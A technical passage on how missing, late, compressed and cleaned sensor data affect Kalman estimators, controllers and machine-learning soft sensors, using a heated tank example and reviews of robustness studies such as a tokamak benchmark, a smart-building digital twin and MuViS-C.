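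A stable process, where |a| is less than 1, has no threshold. The variance levels off at q/(1 − a²) however long the gap lasts. With a = 0.9 and q = 0.04, the limit is 0.21. By then the estimate has returned to the normal value, and the limit is the ordinary variance of the process around it. The tank's temperature behaves like this at constant heating, because fresh feed gradually removes any deviation. The limit no longer holds if a controller keeps adding heat in response to a held reading.

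### A gap budget for the tank's level

If a pump sets the outflow, any extra liquid that flows in stays in the tank, so a = 1 and each missing reading adds q to the variance. After n missing readings, the variance is P + n · q.

Suppose P = 0.01 just after a reading and q = 0.04, with the level in decimetres. The estimate then has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the level wanders by about 2 cm a minute. If the process tolerates a standard deviation of 0.5 dm (5 cm), the variance may rise to 0.25, which gives

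n = (0.25 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 6

The tank can go without six readings, or six minutes of data, before the system has to do something else. The same starting values give different budgets for other processes:

| Missing readings in a row | Stable, a = 0.9 | Level, a = 1 | Unstable, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 1 | 2.2 cm | 2.2 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 3 | 3.2 cm | 3.6 cm | 4.9 cm |
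| 6 | 3.9 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.5 cm |
| 7 | 4.1 cm | 5.4 cm | 13.3 cm |

The unstable process has a budget of three readings. The stable one never reaches 5 cm, since its limit is 4.6 cm.

With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the error is larger than 5 cm about a third of the time. For the estimate to be within 5 cm with 95 per cent probability, the standard deviation can be at most about 2.5 cm, which allows only one missing reading instead of six.

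The formula also assumes that disturbances are random and partly cancel out. If the outlet pump stops and the level rises by a steady 2 cm a minute, it is 12 cm higher after six minutes. Engineers should therefore also divide the tolerated error by the fastest plausible rate of rise, which here gives two and a half minutes. A value of q set for an estimator that receives both flow readings is too small when a gateway restart also interrupts those readings.

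The six-minute limit runs from the time of measurement, so a level reading that arrives four minutes late leaves two minutes. The filter can still use the reading by applying it to the moment of measurement and predicting forward from there, which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 cm for the present level.

### Why bursts are worse than scattered losses

In practice, readings tend to be lost in runs. The Gilbert-Elliott channel, a common model of such losses, has a working state and a failed state. In each time step, a working channel fails with probability f and a failed one recovers with probability g. On average, a share f/(f + g) of readings is lost and an outage lasts 1/g readings.

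Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, study when the expected variance at the end of an outage stays bounded. For a single quantity, the condition is

a²(1 − g) < 1

This condition does not depend on the failure probability f. With a = 1.25, the recovery probability g must exceed 0.36, however rarely the channel fails. If losses are independent, g equals the arrival probability λ, and the condition becomes the one given by Sinopoli and colleagues.

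The level's six-reading budget makes the difference concrete. Both of the following channels lose 10 per cent of the readings.

| | Scattered losses | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability f | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Recovery probability g | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average outage | 1.1 readings | 10 readings |
| Share of outages longer than six readings | 1 in a million | 53 % |
| Budget exceeded, at one reading a minute | Once in about 21 years | 7 to 8 times a day |

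A supplier's promise that a network delivers 90 per cent of its data is therefore little help in judging whether the network is good enough for the tank. Engineers need the distribution of gap lengths, which they can calculate from a log of arrival times.

### Windows, memory and the return of data

Most machine-learning models have no quantity like P that grows during a gap. A model with a fixed input window needs a full set of readings, so the preprocessing software has to impute the missing ones, and the method it uses affects what the model receives. If a missing temperature is stored as 0 °C, for instance, it becomes (0 − 80)/0.5 = −160 after rescaling. If the software instead drops the missing rows, the readings on either side of the gap are treated as consecutive. When the tank warms by 1 °C a minute during start-up and nine readings are missing, those two readings differ by 10 °C,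 and the model receives this as a rise within one minute.

During an outage, the gap is at the newest end of the input window. After the data return, the gap moves towards the oldest end. The tank's forecaster looks back 96 hours, so a gap from noon to 1 p.m. on Monday stays in its input until 1 p.m. on Friday. An operator who saw the connection recover on Monday afternoon may not think of the outage when the forecast looks odd on Wednesday.

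Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), process readings in order and carry an internal state from each to the next. If the program pauses the network during a gap, the state still dates from before the gap when data return, and the first new reading looks like a sudden jump. If the program repeats the last reading during the gap, the state gradually approaches the one a steady process would produce and loses the trend from before the gap.

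Data can also disturb control when it resumes after an interruption. If the screen held 80 °C and the first new reading is 77 °C, the derivative term of the PID controller responds to a fall of 3 °C in one minute, though the tank may have cooled over an hour. A gateway may also deliver 60 stored readings within a second, and a program that treats each one as current then acts on the past hour's data. In *SourceTimestamp on DataValue*, a thread on the OPC Foundation's forum, a developer describes a server that stamps a lost connection with the time of the loss. When the connection returns, the server restores the value's original, earlier timestamp, so the timestamps in the series go backwards.

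Some systems mark late data to prevent such confusion. Sparkplug, a specification for industrial messaging, has a flag for readings that a device stored earlier and that do not describe the current state. The flag lets the receiving system recover data it would otherwise lose in an outage, according to a reply on the mailing list of the Eclipse Foundation's *Sparkplug* working group. According to another post on the list, the receiving module in Ignition leaves the current value alone and writes flagged readings straight into the historian.

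This protects the controller but hides the outage from anyone who later trains a model. The OPC Foundation's *4.5 Timestamps* specifies that OPC UA selects historical data by source timestamp, so a query for Monday noon returns the backfilled readings in their proper places. The archive shows an unbroken curve for an hour in which the live system received nothing. A model trained on it is first exposed to gaps in operation, and a test on held-back data from the same archive will not reveal the problem. Engineers who have stored arrival times can reconstruct which readings were available at each past minute, and train and test the model on those. Without arrival times, they have to cut artificial gaps into the training data and guess how long the real ones were.

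### Missing signals in a fusion experiment

Few studies measure natural gaps and then test models on them. One exception, from nuclear fusion, concerns the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in place with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the plasma escapes control within milliseconds and can damage the machine. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) is a July preprint by a single independent researcher. It uses TokaMark, a benchmark built on records from the British tokamak MAST. Each record covers one "shot", a plasma discharge of two to three seconds. The models use 150 milliseconds of data from 18 signals to predict the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds ahead.

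Gupta first counted missing data in 300 shots. The plasma current and the coil currents, which the machine's control system needs, were never missing. On average, the shots lacked 1.9 per cent of the soft X-ray data, 3.7 per cent of the magnetic flux data, 14.4 per cent of the data from a light sensor, D-alpha, and 15.0 per cent of the data from the interferometer, which measures the plasma's density. The last two figures reached 42.5 per cent in the worst shots. Both instruments start recording on the same trigger, so a late trigger leaves the same gap in both at the start of the shot. Gupta reports identical gaps in every sampled shot, but the interferometer data was missing altogether from 23 shots and the D-alpha data from only 7, so the match can hold only where both instruments recorded.

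The study then damaged the test data in six ways, by default replacing the lost values with zeros:

- random loss of 10, 25 or 50 per cent of all values
- loss of 1, 3 or 6 randomly chosen channels
- loss of each category of signal in turn, to see which ones the models rely on
- a gap of 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the window on all channels, at the start, at a random place or at the end
- joint loss of related instruments, such as the interferometer and D-alpha
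- loss of the last 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the window, as if the sensors failed just before a disruption

The four models were an LSTM, a transformer, a convolutional network (CNN) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and here received summary statistics of each window. The clean error in the table is relative to the spread of the true values, so a value of 1 is as bad as always predicting the average. The robustness score is the clean error divided by the faulty error, averaged over the scenarios, and a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

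| Model | Clean error | Robustness score | Error increase, half of values lost at random | Largest error increase, gap at end of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.494 | 0.841 | 145 % | 37 % |
| LSTM | 0.496 | 0.808 | 57 % | 212 % |
| Transformer | 0.470 | 0.765 | 85 % | 205 % |
| CNN | 0.528 | 0.764 | 201 % | 168 % |

The LSTM's error depended heavily on where the gap fell. It did not change when the first 60 per cent of the window was missing, but it more than tripled, to about 1.55, when the last 20 per cent was missing. That is well above the error of always predicting the average. The LSTM still has the second-best robustness score because the score averages over all scenarios, and only a few of them have gaps at the end of the window.

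Carrying the last valid value forward removed almost all the extra error from randomly missing values in the LSTM and the transformer, even when half the values were missing. When values are lost at random, the last valid one is usually only a step or two old. The software had also interpolated slower signals to 600 time steps, so neighbouring values were often nearly the same, which makes the result look better than it would with one independent reading a minute. When the gap was at the end of the window, the same method held the LSTM's extra error to 1.7 per cent with a tenth of the window missing and 15 per cent with a fifth missing, but it helped much less with longer gaps.

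Gupta also turned the forecasts into alarms that go off when the predicted current drops below a threshold. With clean data, the LSTM's alarms warned of 26 of 50 disruptions. They warned of none when the last quarter of the window was set to zero, and of all 50 when the missing values were replaced by each channel's average. Gupta considers this difference the most important practical finding, but it is weak evidence. Every test shot ended in a disruption, so an alarm that always went off would also have scored 50 out of 50, and the study could not measure false alarms. Gupta also tuned the thresholds on the test shots.

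The ranking of the models is uncertain too. Gupta trained each model only once, on 200 of the 9,270 training shots. For XGBoost, which ranked first, Gupta simulated gaps and random loss by altering a few summary statistics, so its test differed from that of the other models.

Removing the interferometer and D-alpha signals raised every model's error by less than 20 per cent. Gupta suggests that the models had learned to predict without these signals because they were so often missing in training. If so, engineers should leave real gaps in their training data instead of backfilling them. But the signals may contain little information about the plasma current. The study included no model trained on complete data, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

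The percentages of missing data do not apply to a chemical plant, because they come from instruments that start late in a discharge of a few seconds, whereas a tank runs for months. The nearest equivalent in a chemical plant is a start-up or a gateway restart. Instruments that share a trigger resemble channels that share a gateway, and in either setting engineers should test what happens when the whole group is lost at once. The damage from a gap at the end of the window is also relevant well beyond fusion, because every outage in a live plant begins as such a gap.

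Results on slower systems are more mixed. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) removed stretches of up to half the input window from hourly data from four sources. Gaps and stuck sensors generally did the most damage to forecasts for an electricity transformer and for road traffic, while noise was usually worse for a wind turbine and for air quality. When the models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature over 96 hours, instead of all seven channels, errors in the values harmed every model more than missing data did. A plant therefore has to test the effect of gaps on its own forecasting task. Neither study fed a model's output back into a process, so neither covers the tank example, where an hour of held readings changes the temperature itself.

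## What data cleaning removes and what it adds

Before a model receives sensor readings, preprocessing software changes many of them, including some that were correct. The software usually checks the range and rate of change of each reading, removes outliers, smooths the signal, fills gaps, puts all channels on one time grid and normalises them. Li and colleagues cite estimates that preparing data takes up to 80 per cent of the time spent on AI projects. Published accounts of this work give little detail. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) criticises soft-sensor papers for covering it with vague remarks about removing outliers or normalising inputs.

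### Range and rate checks

A range check discards values that the instrument or the process cannot plausibly produce, such as a tank temperature of 250 °C. It catches broken wires and wrong units but misses a thermometer that reads 2 °C low. It can also discard real extremes. If the software treats any level above 95 per cent as missing, the readings disappear when the tank overfills. If a later step then fills gaps with the average, the model may receive a level of 50 per cent.

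Siang and colleagues describe the mistake of removing shutdowns from training data by deleting every feed rate below a threshold. This also deletes low values from normal operation, which may reflect process upsets or instrument problems worth studying. It is safer to look at the trend first and delete the shutdown by its start and end times.

A rate check rejects jumps that are too fast for the process, say more than 5 °C in a minute. If the software compares each new reading with the last accepted one, a single correct jump can make it reject the readings that follow. Suppose a technician replaces a thermometer that read 6 °C low. The reading correctly jumps from 80 to 86 °C, and the check rejects it. The controller keeps receiving 80 °C and does not cool the tank, so the tank stays near 86 °C and the check rejects the next reading too. The software can avoid this by letting the permitted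 change grow with the time since the last accepted reading.

### Outliers and the Hampel rule

In the readings 80.1, 80.0, 80.2, 95.0 and 80.1 °C, the fourth looks wrong. A common rule, which removes any value more than three standard deviations from the average, would keep it. The 95.0 raises the average to 83.1 °C and the standard deviation to 6.0 °C, so the rule accepts values up to 101 °C. Among ten or fewer readings, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the average.

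The rule also works badly when a process has several operating modes, as Siang and colleagues point out. If the tank runs at 80 °C for 95 per cent of the time and at 60 °C for the rest, the average is 79 °C and the standard deviation is about 4.4 °C, so the rule deletes every reading from the 60 °C mode.

The Hampel rule uses medians instead, which a single extreme value hardly moves. Let m be the median of the readings in a window, and let MAD, the median absolute deviation, be the median of their distances from m. The software replaces a reading x with m if

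|x − m| > 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

For normally distributed noise, 1.4826 × MAD estimates the standard deviation. The five readings give the following calculation:

1. In order of size, they are 80.0, 80.1, 80.1, 80.2 and 95.0, so m = 80.1.
2. Their distances from m are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 14.9, so MAD = 0.1.
3. The limit is 3 × 1.4826 × 0.1 = 0.44.
4. The reading of 95.0 is 14.9 from the median, so the software replaces it with 80.1. The other four stay as they are.

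*IDS-Net* (2025), a method for forecasting solar power, uses the rule because outliers distort the average and standard deviation. But the rule works poorly on very steady signals. If three of the five readings are identical, MAD is zero and the software replaces any reading that differs even slightly. Coarse rounding or a deadband can produce such identical readings. A minimum limit, such as the instrument's stated accuracy, prevents the problem.

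The Hampel rule leaves slow drift unchanged. If the readings rise by the same amount every minute, the middle reading of the window is also its median, so its distance from the median is zero however steep the rise.

A short upset, however, may disappear. If a slug of hot feed passes the thermometer and the readings are 80.1, 80.0, 86.0, 87.0 and 80.2 °C, the median is 80.2 and the limit is 0.89, so the software replaces both warm readings with 80.2. *Quantile Tracking Filters for Robust Fencing in Intermittently Nonlinear Filtering* (2019) states that a median window has to be sufficiently longer than twice the duration of the outliers it should remove. A window long enough to remove ten minutes of radio interference will therefore also remove a real ten-minute upset. If the software stores the original value next to the replacement, an engineer can still find the upset later.

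The window is usually centred on the reading being tested, as in *How to spot outliers* (2026), so a five-reading window needs two later readings. A live system must either wait two minutes for them or test the newest reading against the four before it. With the second method, if the temperature really jumps from 80 to 85 °C, the rule replaces the first two readings at the new level and accepts the third, so the jump reaches the controller two minutes late.

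### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces each reading with an average of recent ones. Averaging ten readings taken a minute apart cuts independent noise to about a third. But when the tank warms by 1 °C a minute during start-up, the average is 4.5 °C below the thermometer reading. A two-minute surge of 6 °C raises the average by at most 1.2 °C.

The noise that smoothing removes can also help reveal a fault. A loose contact makes a signal noisier. Frozen electronics remove the noise, so heavy smoothing makes a healthy channel look more like a frozen one.

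Some signals are already smooth before preprocessing begins. Siang and colleagues warn that a channel whose name suggests a raw measurement may hold a value that the control system has filtered, clipped or spliced together. Filtering a signal again during preprocessing adds further delay. The control system's logic diagrams show which channels it has already processed.

### Filling gaps

Suppose the tank is warming by 1 °C a minute. The last reading before a gap is 60 °C, and the next one, six minutes later, is 66 °C. Halfway through the gap, the true temperature is 63 °C.

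| Method | Estimate | Error | Can it run live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 60 °C | −3 °C | Yes |
| Training mean | 80 °C | +17 °C | Yes |
| Linear interpolation | 63 °C | 0 °C | No, it needs the reading of 66 °C |
| Model using heating power and inflow | About 63 °C if the model is accurate | Small | Yes, if those channels still arrive |

The training mean does much better in normal operation, when the tank is close to 80 °C anyway, but it would still give 80 °C if the liquid overheated during the gap.

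Interpolation looks best in the table, but it puts information about later readings into the training data. The interpolated value one minute into the gap is 61 °C, and extending the line from the last reading through that value gives the reading five minutes later. A forecaster trained and tested on such data can score well by extending the line, which isn't available in a live plant because the later reading hasn't arrived yet.

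Model-based estimation methods include the Kalman filter and machine-learning models that use related channels. Eskue and Macali (2026), in *Ensuring Data Accuracy, Completeness, and Interpretation in Advanced Manufacturing*, consider simple methods adequate for short gaps and slowly changing data. For harder cases, they tested two models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They deleted values of one variable at random (the paper gives the share as 10 per cent in one passage and 20 per cent in another) and had the models estimate them. An ordinary neural network explained about 83 per cent of the variance. A network combined with a Gaussian process, which also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, explained almost 87 per cent. This uncertainty grew where the signal changed sharply.

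The test was fairly easy because the other variables remained available, whereas a gateway failure might interrupt them too. Eskue and Macali also did not compare the models with repeating the last value or interpolating, which often work well when the missing values are scattered. They do not settle whether a controller should act on an estimate when an error could be devastating.

### Missingness masks

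A missingness mask lets a model distinguish gaps filled by repeating the last measurement from real readings of a steady tank. The mask is an extra input with a 1 for each measured value and a 0 for each imputed one. For example, the readings 80.1, 80.1, 80.1 come with 1, 0, 0 if the last two were filled in, and with 1, 1, 1 if all three were measured. Some models also receive the time since the last real reading.

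A missing value can itself carry information. A sample line may be more likely to clog when the product thickens, so a gap in the analyser's readings may indicate thick product. A level transmitter that sends nothing above its range stops reporting when the tank is too full. When the chance of a gap depends on the missing value in this way, the recorded readings are a biased sample, and their average is a poor substitute for the missing values.

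One risk of masks is that a model can learn the habits of the plant's staff from them. If technicians clean the analyser only on days of low production, the model may associate missing readings with low production and give wrong estimates once the cleaning schedule changes. A mask is useless if the training archive contains no gaps, for instance because gateways have backfilled them all.

### Resampling and normalisation

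Resampling onto a common time grid can make data look more informative than they are. If the laboratory analyses one sample a week and someone retrieves hourly values, the archive returns 168 copies of each result. A random split then puts copies of the same result into both the training and the test data, which inflates the test score. Siang and colleagues also stress that a laboratory result belongs with the readings from when the operator took the sample, which may be hours or days before the result came back. Averaging onto a coarser grid instead removes detail, so the two-minute surge of 6 °C becomes 0.2 °C in an hourly average.

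Normalisation stops channels with large numbers from dominating the others. It usually uses a fixed average and standard deviation, which leaves the full thermometer bias in the model's input. Some forecasting models instead subtract the average of the current input window. This completely removes a bias of 1.2 °C that is present throughout the window, but it also removes the difference between a tank at 80 °C and one at 85 °C, which a soft sensor needs to estimate the concentration.

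### What the historian has already discarded

The historian may discard most of the readings before anyone prepares training data. AVEVA's PI historian can do this in two steps. The first is a deadband, which AVEVA calls exception reporting. When a value falls outside the deadband, the system sends that value and the previous one.

The second step, swinging-door compression, keeps only the readings needed to redraw the signal with straight lines. According to AVEVA's *Compression testing*, the software draws a line from the last stored value to the newest reading and stores nothing as long as all readings in between lie within a set deviation of that line. When a new reading breaks this condition, the software stores the previous reading and starts again from there. A later query returns points interpolated between the stored values.

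According to Bregenzer (2023), in *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance*, the aim is to filter out noise while still recording significant process changes. The setting determines which changes count as significant. The trade magazine Control Global mentions a habitual setting of 1 per cent. If this means 1 per cent of the thermometer's 100 °C range, the permitted deviation is 1 °C, which is twice the standard deviation of the tank's temperature, and the archive loses most of the normal fluctuation.

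*The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Shoukat Choudhury and Shah, 2004) reports how compression changed three flow records from BP plants, each covering almost three hours at one reading every ten seconds. Compression reduced the variance and shifted the average slightly. It also made the flows look more predictable, so the loops scored worse on a test of control quality than they should have. Two of the three signals passed a test for linearity before compression but failed it when the archive kept only one reading in four (a compression factor of 4).

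Thornhill and colleagues recommend using archived data for such analyses only up to a compression factor of 3, and then with caution. This limit is a rule of thumb based on three signals. In a set of 21 channels from another company, only five met it, and the highest factor was about 94. Rockwell Automation's *Snapshot and archive counters* describes data as over-compressed only above 10:1, so a plant can follow its supplier's guidance and still have an archive that is, by the stricter rule, unsuitable for training.

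Engineers can detect compression without access to the historian's settings. On a straight line, each reading is the average of its two neighbours, so

y(next) − 2 · y + y(previous) = 0

If this holds for 900 of 1,000 readings, only about 100 are real and the compression factor is about 10. The check needs a small tolerance for rounding errors. It is worthwhile even where compression is now off. Siang and colleagues note that many plants turned it off when storage became cheap, but their older data remain compressed. In a record that covers both periods, the noise suddenly increases when compression stops, although nothing happened in the plant.

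Compressed data can make a model look better than it is. Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) trained the same types of model on raw and on compressed data in *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, a Saudi Aramco study that relies mostly on synthetic signals. For temperature, the mean absolute error of linear regression fell from 0.20 to 0.04 with compression, while that of ARMA, a classical time-series model, rose from 0.23 to 0.70. The team suggests that compression filtered out noise. But if the compressed series consisted of straight lines interpolated between the readings that were kept, a model could predict the rest of a line from any two neighbouring points on it. In a separate trial, compression kept 32 of 1,000 temperature readings, so a line covered about 32 readings on average. The paper describes no test in which a model trained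 on compressed data had to predict raw readings, which a live model would have to do.

### When training and live data take different routes

Compression is one of several reasons a model's live inputs can differ from its training data, even when the sensors and process have not changed.

| Step | Training data | Live data | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Lines between stored values | Current readings | More noise than in training |
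| Outlier removal | Window includes later readings | Past readings only | Real jumps arrive late |
| Gaps | Interpolated or backfilled | Last value held | Unfamiliar flat stretches |
| Selection | Engineers delete start-ups and odd weeks | Everything arrives | No training for unusual states |
| Normalisation | Standard deviation of the compressed archive | The same constant, applied to raw readings | Fluctuations look too large |

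Faqehi and colleagues report that compression made the standard deviation 8 per cent too small. Dividing raw readings by this standard deviation makes every fluctuation look about 9 per cent larger than it should.

The most direct remedy is to store the exact inputs that the live model receives and use them for later training. If those inputs weren't stored but their arrival times were, engineers can replay the uncompressed readings through the same program that runs in the plant. They can also run the model on both the live input and the archived version of the same hour. Any difference between the two outputs must come from the data handling.

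### Reconciling readings with a mass balance

The steps so far treat each channel mostly on its own. Data reconciliation adjusts several readings together until they satisfy a physical law. If the tank's level is constant, inflow must equal outflow. Suppose the meters show 110 and 100 litres a minute, with standard errors of 2 and 1. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its squared error gives a common flow of

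(110/4 + 100/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 102 litres a minute

This is a sensible compromise if both errors are random. But if the inflow meter is biased and the true flow is 100, reconciliation moves the correct outflow reading by 2 litres a minute. Engineers therefore test the imbalance before reconciling the readings. Random errors would give it a standard deviation of √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 litres a minute, so a difference of 10 litres a minute suggests a faulty meter or a leak. The readings should come from the uncompressed stream, since Thornhill and colleagues warn that compression shifts the average, which can look like a leak.

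### A simulated building with known true values

In a real plant, it is hard to measure how much these errors matter once a controller acts on the data, because nobody knows the true values. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, August 2026) uses a simulation to get around this problem. The simulation covers 20 zones in four buildings over 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller decides whether to increase a zone's ventilation by 80 per cent, which it should do when carbon dioxide (CO2) reaches 1,000 parts per million (ppm). The CO2 level moves towards a new equilibrium with a time constant of 45 minutes.

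The simulation computes the true CO2 level and then a sensor reading with noise, drift and missing values. The drift is a random walk with a standard deviation of 6 ppm a day, so it can go up or down. Saad Saoud compared five controllers:

- one that never increases the ventilation
- a reference controller that receives the true values
- one that uses the latest raw reading
- one that uses the median of the last three valid readings
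- one with "fault-aware" cleaning, which adds range and jump checks to the median and falls back on the number of occupants if it has no CO2 estimate

All five controllers had to base their decisions on information from the previous interval. In each of 100 runs, occupancy, weather and sensor errors were the same for all five, so any difference came from the controllers. A mismatch is a decision that differs from the reference controller's.

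| Controller | Mismatched decisions | Time above 1,000 ppm | Average CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra ventilation | 41.3 % | 48.2 % | 1,416 ppm |
| True values | 0 % | 41.3 % | 1,037 ppm |
| Raw readings | 2.6 % | 41.3 % | 1,037 ppm |
| Median of three | 6.3 % | 41.2 % | 1,040 ppm |
| Fault-aware cleaning | 6.3 % | 41.2 % | 1,040 ppm |

With 96 decisions a day, the raw readings led to about two and a half mismatches per zone per day, while the median led to six because it delays the controller's response. If the last three readings are 940, 980 and 1,020 ppm, the latest one requires more ventilation, but the median is 980, so the controller waits another 15 minutes. When CO2 falls again, the controller switches the extra ventilation off too late. Saad Saoud confirmed that the median was the cause by adding the cleaning steps one at a time. The median alone raised mismatches to 6.3 per cent,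 whereas the other steps left them at 2.6 per cent. The range check could not have helped, because the simulated sensor already clipped its readings to the same limits of 380 and 5,000 ppm.

More severe faults increased the mismatches, and the median remained worse throughout:

| Condition | Raw readings | Median of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 % of readings missing | 3.9 % | 6.9 % |
| Four times the drift, 20 % missing | 5.3 % | 7.4 % |
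| Eight times the drift | 7.0 % | 8.6 % |

The CO2 results hardly changed. Even with eight times the drift, the share of time above 1,000 ppm with the controller that used raw readings differed from the reference by 0.2 percentage points. Saad Saoud had defined a material difference in advance as 10 per cent mismatches, 2 percentage points in the time above 1,000 ppm, or 1 point on a 100-point comfort scale. None of the 48 combinations of controller, drift and missing data in the main stress test reached any of these limits.

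This reassuring result is due in large part to the study's design. Unnecessary and missed ventilation were about equally frequent, so their effects largely cancelled in the averages. The time above 1,000 ppm was also an insensitive measure, since even perfect information lowered it by only 7 percentage points compared with no extra ventilation. A controller could lose more than a quarter of that benefit and still meet a limit of 2 points. The simulation was not calibrated to any real building. Saad Saoud names a constant bias, which would push decisions in one direction, as an important next test.

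The study is good evidence that a cleaning step can make decisions worse in a plant, and that engineers should test it together with the controller. It doesn't show that plants tolerate drift, because all its controllers followed fixed rules and none had an integral term. In the tank, an integral term turns a bias of 1.2 °C into a temperature error of 1.2 °C that nothing cancels.

The harm a median of three can do depends on how long its delay is compared with the system's response time. In the study's building, it delayed a steady rise by one reading, or 15 minutes, which is a third of the time constant. With one reading a minute, the same filter delays the tank's temperature by one minute, which matters little if the tank takes an hour to respond. A pressure loop that responds within a few seconds could start to oscillate if a filter delayed its readings by even one second.

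## How far models degrade on faulty inputs, and what training changes

Two soft sensors that are equally accurate on good data can respond very differently to a faulty input. If a tank's thermometer reads 1.2 °C too high, one model's estimate may hardly change while the other's becomes useless.

### Why equally accurate models respond differently

A linear model multiplies each reading x by a weight w and adds up the results:

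estimate = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + constant

An error b in the first reading moves the estimate by w₁ · b, whatever the other readings are. The weights come from past data, which provide little information about how to divide the weight between two strongly correlated inputs.

Suppose a model estimates a liquid's temperature from two adjacent thermometers. As long as their readings agree to within a few hundredths of a degree, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give almost the same estimate as weights of 5 and −4, because both pairs add up to 1. With little training data, chance patterns in the small differences between the readings can produce the large opposing weights. If the first thermometer then drifts by 1.2 °C, the estimate is off by 0.6 °C with the even weights and by 6 °C with the opposing ones.

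Ridge regression, a common remedy, adds a training penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 0.5 for the even pair and 41 for the opposing pair, so ridge regression strongly favours the even pair.

A decision tree compares readings with thresholds, and each path through the comparisons ends in a fixed output. If the highest temperature threshold in the tree is 80.5 °C, readings of 82 °C and 182 °C lead to the same output. This limits how much one faulty channel can change the output, both in a single tree and in XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees. Even a bias of 0.1 °C may still change the output if it pushes a reading across a threshold.

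Many neural networks consist of units whose output is zero below some input value and rises in a straight line above it. Far outside the training data, the network's output also follows a straight line, so its error can keep growing as the fault grows. The output is also hard to predict when every reading is within its normal range but the combination never occurred in training, such as a high temperature with low heating power.

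### One faulty channel at a time

MuViS-C, the benchmark that Brandt and colleagues built from their fault formulas, compares models in this respect on nine datasets. Three cover racing cars, two cover air pollution in Beijing, and the other four cover tyre temperature, battery charge, heart rate and the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant. In each dataset, a model estimates one quantity from 6 to 33 sensor channels.

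The team trained six kinds of model on unaltered data. It then damaged the test data with ten kinds of fault, one channel at a time, at 20 severities. For the 33 channels of the Tennessee Eastman process, this makes 6,600 tests per model. Each test yields a root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Three measures summarise the results:

- mPC = the average RMSE over all faults, channels and severities
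- rPC = mPC / RMSE on clean data
- s_cross = the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes the model no better than always predicting the training average

The first is an absolute error in the units of the estimated quantity, the second is a degradation ratio, and the third describes the worst case.

The table shows geometric means over the nine datasets. Both error columns are relative to the best model on each dataset, so a model with a value of 1 would have the lowest error on every dataset. Dividing one column by the other does not give the degradation ratio, because the best model differs between clean and faulty data.

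| Model | Clean error | Error with faults (mPC) | Degradation ratio (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trees) | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| PatchTSMixer | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |
| xLSTM-Mixer (recurrent) | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| TST (plain transformer) | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional) | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data, but its error more than doubled on average when a single channel was faulty. The two tree models had the lowest errors on faulty data. Brandt and colleagues suggest that something in the way trees represent data makes them robust. Extreme readings have a limited effect on tree models, which would fit this explanation, but the benchmark does not test it.

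A model with a low degradation ratio can still have a high error. ModernTCN estimated heart rate with an error of 2.4 beats a minute on clean data and 5.3 with faults, while XGBoost's error rose from 9.5 to 12.4. XGBoost has the better ratio, but ModernTCN is the better choice for estimating heart rate because its error is lower even with faults. For tyre temperature, XGBoost is the better choice when inputs are faulty. Its error rose only from 3.7 to 4.4 degrees, while ModernTCN's rose from 2.4 to 11.4, which is worse than always predicting the average.

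The kind of fault mattered as much as the model:

| Fault | Average degradation ratio |
|---|---|
| Stuck value | 1.922 |
| Bias | 1.809 |
| Linear drift within the window | 1.552 |
| Noise | 1.547 |
| Scaling | 1.460 |
| Spikes | 1.189 |
| Clipping | 1.134 |
| Soft clipping | 1.073 |

These averages cover the six models and three specially trained transformers. The table leaves out two further variants of drift and scaling. Clipping did little damage partly because most readings are close to the average, so the limits do not affect them until the severity is high. Bias degraded the models more than drift, which reaches its full size only at the end of the window. The ratios for bias are the better guide to an aged thermometer, and among the six models without special training they range from 1.548 for XGBoost to 2.978 for ModernTCN.

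For a stuck sensor, the severity sets only the value at which the channel sticks. Even at the lowest severity, 0.05, where the channel sticks close to its average, all its information is lost. This may be why XGBoost reached the worst-case threshold for tyre temperature at that severity. A model can therefore have a low s_cross because it depends on one essential channel, and not necessarily because small biases degrade its predictions.

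The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the team trained each model only once per dataset. In mPC, XGBoost's lead was statistically significant over only two of the other eight models, PatchTSMixer and one of the specially trained transformers.

### The small losses on the Tennessee Eastman process

Faulty inputs seem to do little harm on the only chemical plant in MuViS-C, where five of the six models have a degradation ratio of 1.01 or less and ModernTCN has 1.059. However, a model can also have a low ratio because it learned little in the first place.

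The paper's appendices allow a check on this, because they also give the error with faults as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average. For XGBoost this fraction is 0.768, and dividing it by the degradation ratio of 1.007 gives 0.76 for clean data. The same calculation gives 0.76 to 0.83 across all six models, so even without faults their error was only 17 to 24 per cent lower than that from always predicting the average.

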